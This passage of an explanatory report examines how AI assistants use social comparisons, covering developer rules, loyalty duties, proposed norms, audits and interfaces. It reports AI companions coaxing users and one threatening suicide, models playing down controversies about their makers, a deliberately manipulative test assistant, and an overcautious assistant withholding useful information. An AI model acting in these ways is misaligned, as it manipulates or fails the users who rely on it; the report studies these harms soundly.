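| adds shame | Allowed unless the pressure is severe | Probably allowed |
| waits until the user is low | Possibly aggressive, if the misfortune is serious | Possibly unfair, if the injury is substantial |

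### What AI companies tell their models

AI companies publish rules that go further than the law on selective comparisons. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution describes how the company wants its model, Claude, to behave. It says Claude should basically never deceive people, which includes deliberately creating false impressions through "technically true statements or selective framings". Claude would break this rule if it chose one group out of 20 to make a user's spending look bad, even if the figure was true.

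The constitution also tells Claude not to use techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass people's rational agency. Claude may appeal to emotion only when the appeal is accurate and relevant, which would rule out most uses of shame about takeaways. If Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, it should take that as a sign that something has gone wrong. Operators can restrict what Claude does and give it a sales role, but they can't turn it against its users.

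OpenAI's Model Spec, its rules for how its models should behave, forbids an assistant from steering users in pursuit of "an agenda of its own". In the February 2025 version, steering could include psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts and selective emphasis. However, an assistant that helps an operator sell meal kits would be serving the operator's agenda, not its own. OpenAI sets rules for operators partly through its usage policies, which since October 2025 have forbidden using its services to manipulate or deceive people or to exploit their vulnerabilities.

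Neither company gives a definition that would settle the disputed cases. For example, an operator might tell an assistant to mention the peer average whenever a user asks about spending, because this sells meal kits. Suppose the average is accurate and the peer group is a sensible comparison. Whether the instruction works against users' interests then depends on whether the meal kits suit them, and the model may not have that information.

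Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework addresses a much larger danger. Since September 2025, it has included a capability threshold for models whose manipulative abilities someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing harm on a severe scale. It calls for extra safeguards when a model reaches that threshold. The framework isn't meant for deciding whether an assistant should tell someone how their neighbours spend money, and a model far below the threshold could still mislead someone with such a comparison.

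**An operator can select a misleading figure before the assistant receives it.** Rules for models can only govern how a model uses the information it has. Suppose an operator's software calculates 20 spending averages, picks the lowest and sends the assistant only a line stating that similar customers spend $300. The assistant repeats the figure without framing anything selectively, but the user gets the same misleading message as if it had. The developer's contract with the operator may forbid this, but the developer would have to inspect the operator's software to detect it.

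Outsiders have an even harder time checking. Operators can usually keep their instructions confidential, and a conversation doesn't show what behavior training rewarded. Published rules describe how a company wants its models to behave, but they don't prove that the models behave that way.

A regulator could use test accounts to look for rigged comparisons. If it set up 100 accounts with typical spending, fair comparison groups should put roughly half of them above average. If the assistant told nearly all of them that they spent too much, the regulator would have reason to ask the operator to explain. But the accounts would need realistic bank records, and an operator that rigged comparisons only for certain users, or only at certain moments, could still pass the test.

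No law requires these companies to adopt these particular rules, but publishing them has legal consequences. The FTC has long treated companies' broken privacy promises as deceptive, and it could treat broken promises about manipulation the same way. A flat promise, such as "we use the same reference group for everyone", would be easier to enforce than a statement about the character a company hopes its model will have.

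## Which norms should govern comparison by AI assistants?

When an assistant compares a user with other people, it should use a true figure and a relevant group, and have a reason the user would accept. Current law only partly requires this, but it would put little burden on an honest operator. Rules about shame, refusal and vulnerable users are also worth having, though they conflict more often with other things people want, such as a straight answer or lower emissions.

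### A right not to be manipulated, or a duty of loyalty?

In *The Right Not To Be Manipulated*, Sunstein (2025) argues for a moral right but worries that a general legal right would be vague and cover too much. He would start by banning the worst practices, such as hidden terms. In the Guardian's *Why we need a right not to be manipulated* (2025), he compares the idea to the right to privacy in 1890, when two American lawyers proposed it without being entirely clear about what it included.

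Sunstein's *Manipulation As Theft* (2022) defends a right not to be manipulated by appealing to dignity and autonomy, but also argues that manipulation replaces a person's own choice with that of an outsider who knows less about their life. This second argument applies to a budgeting assistant that can see what a user spends on takeaway food but not how tired they are after work. The argument weakens as assistants learn more about people.

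A reviewer in the Morning Star called Sunstein's approach "extremely limited", because manipulation is almost everywhere in advertising. A narrow legal right against practices such as billing people for services they never ordered would certainly not cover most comparisons, including a remark about takeaways.

A duty of loyalty would cover more. *The Fake Friend Dilemma* (Erickson, 2026) describes users who trust an assistant because it seems supportive, while it pursues goals that differ from theirs. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (Erickson, 2026) proposes treating assistants as fiduciaries. A fiduciary, such as a doctor or lawyer, has a legal duty to act in a client's best interests and may not profit at the client's expense without consent. If a platform had taken money from payday lenders, for example, its assistant would have to disclose this to a user who asked about small-business loans.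 A company could still try to keep users chatting, but only if this didn't harm them.

An advantage of loyalty as a norm is that it can be applied without first defining manipulation. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) describes an AI agent that prompts someone to stand up because their vital signs suggest a health risk, and another that gives the same prompt mainly to satisfy an insurer. The second agent clearly isn't putting the user first, even if it's debatable whether it is manipulative.

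One objection is that software is a tool, and people don't expect loyalty from tools such as hammers. Erickson replies that hammers don't act as advisers, and that a duty of loyalty could fall on the companies behind the assistant. A harder problem is that the operator often pays for the assistant while the user relies on it, so it isn't obvious who the client is. Developers also have their own interests. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, found that some AI systems play down controversies about the companies that made them.

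Both ideas can lead to rules about process or about outcomes. A process rule might require an assistant to match every user to a group in the same way, which an auditor can check before anyone is harmed. An outcome rule might require that comparisons don't make users more anxious, which takes an experiment to check. A sensible set of norms needs both kinds of rule, because an honest comparison can still do harm and a dishonest one can do good.

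### Eight norms

**Any figure an assistant uses in a comparison should be true, and the assistant should be able to give its source.** An invented average contains no information about other people, so it gives users no reason to change. But good data on other people can be scarce. *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* (Song, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) tested a system that sent 54 people daily messages encouraging them to walk more. Some were social comparisons that GPT-4 Turbo wrote using the person's survey answers and a note about their day. The paper's list of inputs includes nothing about how much similar people walked. With only those inputs, a model can write that many people struggle to find time for exercise, which is vague but probably true, whereas any percentage would be a guess. An operator could allow the vague remark but store the dataset, date and calculation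 behind every number, so that an auditor can check it.

**The comparison group should be relevant, and the assistant should name it.** Otherwise the assistant can produce almost any gap by changing the group. The best objection is that often no single group is the right one. In the takeaway example, the user spent 40% more than one reasonable group and 7% less than another. An honest assistant could give both figures. To check compliance, an auditor needs a log of every group the software tried. If it tried 20 and reported the one with the widest gap, the operator should explain why.

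**The comparison should serve an aim the user holds.** An average can help someone who wants to save money, but it isn't a standard that everyone ought to meet. El-Sayed and colleagues point to widespread demand for persuasive techniques in educational coaching and weight management. But the norm may be too narrow, because a user who doesn't care about saving water in a drought still affects everyone who shares the supply. An auditor could change the stated aim in a test account and see whether the comparisons change with it.

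**The assistant should be able to disclose why it made the comparison without losing the user's trust.** For example, it could say "I chose this group because they live in your city and have the same size of household", but not "I chose it because it made your spending look worst". This test rules out both rigged groups and hidden commissions. It is imperfect, however, because some users would trust an assistant whatever it disclosed. Smith and colleagues also cite earlier research in which disclosure made people feel more pressure to follow advice they distrusted. An operator could check for lost trust by giving a random half of users the real reason and counting how many in each half turn comparisons off.

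**The assistant should not add shame or publish a ranking.** Shame gives the user no further information, and a public ranking hurts the people at the bottom most. But being watched produced some of the largest effects in the field trials, and a ban on anything unpleasant would encourage flattery. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) warns that an AI that is always friendly may remove the friction that leads people to correct their beliefs and behaviour. The norm should therefore restrict what the assistant adds to the comparison figure and still let the assistant give bad news. One check is to delete a suspect sentence, such as "Most people your age have learned to cook", and see whether the user loses any information.

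**Refusing should be easy.** Few of the New York households that would rather not have received gas reports cancelled them, so a low cancellation rate doesn't show that people want comparisons. Telling an assistant "stop comparing me" should be enough, and the request should still apply next month. Some companies design their products to make refusal hard. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) studied 16 young adults in romantic relationships with AI companions, which coaxed them to keep talking and claimed to need their care. One companion threatened suicide when the user suggested ending the relationship. The main drawback of easy refusal is that people who would benefit from a comparison may turn it off. Auditors can test whether an assistant respects refusals by refusing comparisons and counting how many they get afterwards.

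**Vulnerable users need extra care.** Zhao, Gu and Gu (2026), in *Psychologically Potent, Computationally Invisible*, note that social comparison can disproportionately harm young people and people with symptoms of anxiety or depression. But to protect these users individually, an assistant has to identify them, and an operator could use the same information to exploit them. Operators can avoid some of this profiling by turning off comparisons about weight and food for everyone unless the user asks. They can also keep any sign of distress away from the software that chooses what to sell, and an auditor can check where that data goes.

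**An assistant should not choose how to frame its advice based on engagement alone.** People may keep returning to something that makes them unhappy. In one version of Song and colleagues' system, an algorithm used people's ratings of how appropriate, relatable or useful messages were to learn which of four types to send. Across all versions, comparison messages averaged 3.1 out of 5, and messages about the benefits of exercise averaged 3.7. Such ratings are a better target than time spent in an app, but they don't show whether a message helps. Among the 28 people with matching surveys from before and after the study, agreement that exercise is a waste of time rose slightly, though this could easily have been chance.

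An AI coach has to give some weight to engagement, since it can't help people who don't use it. An auditor can check how much weight engagement gets by reading the goal the algorithm maximises. Song and colleagues made this easier by having the algorithm choose the type of message and the language model write it. When a language model does both, an auditor has no separate rule to inspect.

### The case for lighter rules

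Strict limits on comparison could prevent users from getting useful information. Sunstein (2025) argues in *Brave New World?* that AI "choice engines", which help people choose products, could greatly improve welfare by making up for poor information and biases while leaving people free to choose. If an overcautious assistant never mentions that a user pays twice as much for insurance as similar customers, the user may keep overpaying for years.

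Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* argues that the greatest danger of a choice engine is its success, because people will stop wanting to override it if it is right often enough. This is a good reason to let users see and question a comparison, but a weak reason to withhold it.

Effects of 1% or 2% are a better argument against expensive rules than against all eight norms. If comparisons do so little, users lose little when an operator drops one it can't support, and a small average effect can hide serious harm to a few people. A small budgeting app could store the source of an average at almost no cost, but it would probably drop the comparison if it first had to run a trial with thousands of users. All operators could follow the cheap norms, such as using true figures, naming the comparison group and making comparisons easy to refuse. Regulators could then require tests of well-being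 only from large operators and from those that deal with health, debt or work.

### A fitness coach and a user with an eating disorder

Suppose a user asks an AI fitness coach how her running compares with that of other women her age. She runs more than 90% of them do. The figure is accurate, the comparison group makes sense, she asked for it, and the coach has no reason to shame her. But she has an eating disorder and exercises compulsively, so even this flattering answer could harm her by giving her a ranking she feels she has to keep.

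Here the norms of serving the user's aims and taking extra care conflict. Erickson suggests weighing how severe and likely a harm is, whether it is acute or chronic, and whether it affects anyone else. The possible harm is severe, and the user doesn't need the figure to look after her health. The coach shouldn't lie, but it can say it would rather not compare her with others and explain why. It can also suggest that she talk to a doctor.

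The coach will often be wrong about who is ill. Suppose 2% of its 10,000 users have an eating disorder, and it flags 90% of them and 5% of everyone else. It would flag 180 people with an eating disorder and 490 without one, so nearly three-quarters of its flags would be mistakes. If the coach only stops making comparisons, those 490 people lose very little, so weak evidence can justify that precaution. Weak evidence can't justify drastic steps like locking people out of the app or telling them they are ill, because mistakes would then be serious.

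### A workplace assistant that ranks staff

Imagine a call centre whose assistant helps staff answer customers and also tells them each week how they rank by number of calls handled. The employer has a legitimate interest in performance, but the worker may not share the aim of handling more calls. Opting out is also hard, because a worker who turns off the ranking may look as if they have something to hide.

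The employer can judge its staff openly without using the assistant they rely on for help. If it does use the assistant, staff should know that the employer asked for the ranking and who else can see it. Otherwise the assistant becomes the "fake friend" that Erickson describes, because staff may tell it about their difficulties without realising that it also works for their employer.

The call centre should also compare people who do similar work, because a complaint takes longer to handle than a password reset. But an average for a narrow group can reveal a colleague's figures. If a team of three averages 40 calls, a worker who handled 45 and knows that one colleague handled 30 can work out that the other handled 45. The norm of naming a relevant group therefore conflicts with privacy in small teams, where the assistant may have to use a larger group or make no comparison.

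Ranking may not be worth this trouble, given how the Los Angeles doctors reacted to it. In the experiment on choosing peers, workers who chose their own were about as productive as those assigned a high performer, and less stressed. A call centre could start by offering that choice in private and measuring stress as well as calls.

### A utility whose chatbot annoys some customers

A utility's chatbot tells customers how their electricity use compares with that of similar homes. Unlike the fitness coach's comparisons, these benefit other people by reducing emissions, but some customers find them irritating and don't want to use less electricity. Sunstein suggests that choice engines might consider such harms to others, and might nudge or even require consumers to do so too. A strict duty of loyalty to the customer would mostly rule this out.

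The norm of easy refusal would reduce energy savings much less if the utility compared households by default than if it waited for them to sign up. At the average saving in the later Opower trials, comparing a million households would save about 141 million kWh a year. If a third of them refused, as many as preferred not to get the New York reports, the saving would fall to about 93 million kWh. If only the 1.5% who signed up in Ohio were compared, it would be about 2 million kWh. These figures assume that every household saves the same amount. A chatbot that asks during a conversation would probably persuade more than 1.5% to say yes, but the gap is large enough to favour comparing by default and letting people opt out.

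The annoyance matters, but in New York most of the people who didn't want the reports would have paid no more than a dollar to avoid them. That is a reason to make opting out easy rather than to abolish the comparison. The utility should also say openly that it wants people to use less energy, and it should avoid making the comparison at bad times, such as when a customer is reporting a power cut.

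### Auditing the figures and the wording

Auditors can check statistics by sampling. If they recalculate 300 randomly chosen comparisons and find no errors, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all comparisons are wrong. This catches invented figures, but auditors still need the log of rejected groups to catch selectively chosen comparisons.

*Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026) lists measures for organisations, including logging conversations where manipulation is a risk, writing down what separates legitimate influence from manipulation, and collecting complaints. An inspector can easily confirm that a company has these procedures, but a company could have them all and still mislead its users.

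Developers can also test a model before release with *CogManip* (2026), a benchmark of manipulative behaviour in longer conversations. Its consumer scenarios test whether a model steers purchases through selective information or comparative framing. The benchmark can't detect whether an operator later gives the model a misleading average.

Zhao and colleagues give reason for caution about relying on another language model to read the conversations and flag every comparison. They asked 67 students in Hong Kong to collect posts from Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social network, and to label each by whether its author seemed better off than they were, worse off, or neither. GPT-5 matched 52% of the labels in the test set, where guessing would match about a third. A smaller model trained on such posts matched 68%. Two other students from the same population matched only 63% and 68%, so the task is difficult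 partly because readers react differently.

However, GPT-5 tended to miss comparisons. It labelled more than half of the posts that had prompted one as neutral, while the other students labelled about a fifth that way. It did better on 21 posts that the researchers had an AI write, some to prompt a comparison and others to avoid one, and labelled 20 correctly. Newer models may improve on this, but an automated audit will probably detect explicit comparisons, such as "40% more than people like you", more reliably than implied ones, such as a story about a friend who cooks every night.

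### Testing whether comparisons make people feel worse

Operators already run randomised tests to see which message changes behaviour. In a test that adds the comparison for only some users, they could also ask participants about stress, guilt and whether they want the messages to continue. The test should run for months, because annoyance or shame may build up.

Harm to a minority of users can be hard to detect in the average effect. Suppose a comparison lowers the well-being of 5% of users by half a standard deviation and doesn't affect the rest. The average effect is 0.025 standard deviations, and by the formula used earlier for energy trials, a test would need about 25,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A test of only the affected users would need about 63 in each group. Operators should therefore look separately at people likely to be at risk, such as those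 in debt. They shouldn't deliberately expose people with eating disorders to comparisons to measure the harm.

### Interfaces that flag manipulative tactics

Users can also get help spotting manipulation during the conversation. DISARM, the interface that Smith and colleagues built for the labelling experiment described earlier, shows a warning after the assistant's third reply. It then adds tags under the replies to mark emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Users can click on a reply to highlight the manipulative phrase, see how it may be working on them, and learn which hidden incentive it serves.

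People without the labels moved an average of 15.3 points out of 100 towards the assistant's harmful aim, compared with 3.3 points for people with them. The labels also lowered trust in the assistant's good intentions from 5.0 to 3.5 on a seven-point scale, but had a smaller effect on whether people planned to follow its advice.

Even with the labels, users offered no resistance in about 40% of their messages. They challenged the assistant's motives in fewer than 5% and disputed its arguments about six times as often. Smith and colleagues suggest that interfaces could help people ask for evidence or another perspective. For social comparisons, the interface might include a button that shows the other groups the assistant could have compared the user with.

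The experiment doesn't show that such a tool would work outside the laboratory. DISARM knew which tactics to label because the manipulative assistant wrote down its plan before each reply, and a dishonest company would be unlikely to share that plan. When two of the researchers tried to identify tactics from the text alone, they agreed only moderately, and a language model's labels barely matched either of theirs. Every participant also talked to a manipulative assistant, so the experiment couldn't measure how often the labels would put people off honest advice.

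A comparison interface could avoid much of this detection problem by showing facts the operator already has. Next to "40% more than people like you", it could show the source of the figure, the size of the group, how the operator chose the group, and any commission the operator earns. Users could then judge the comparison without a label, and an auditor could check that the details were true.
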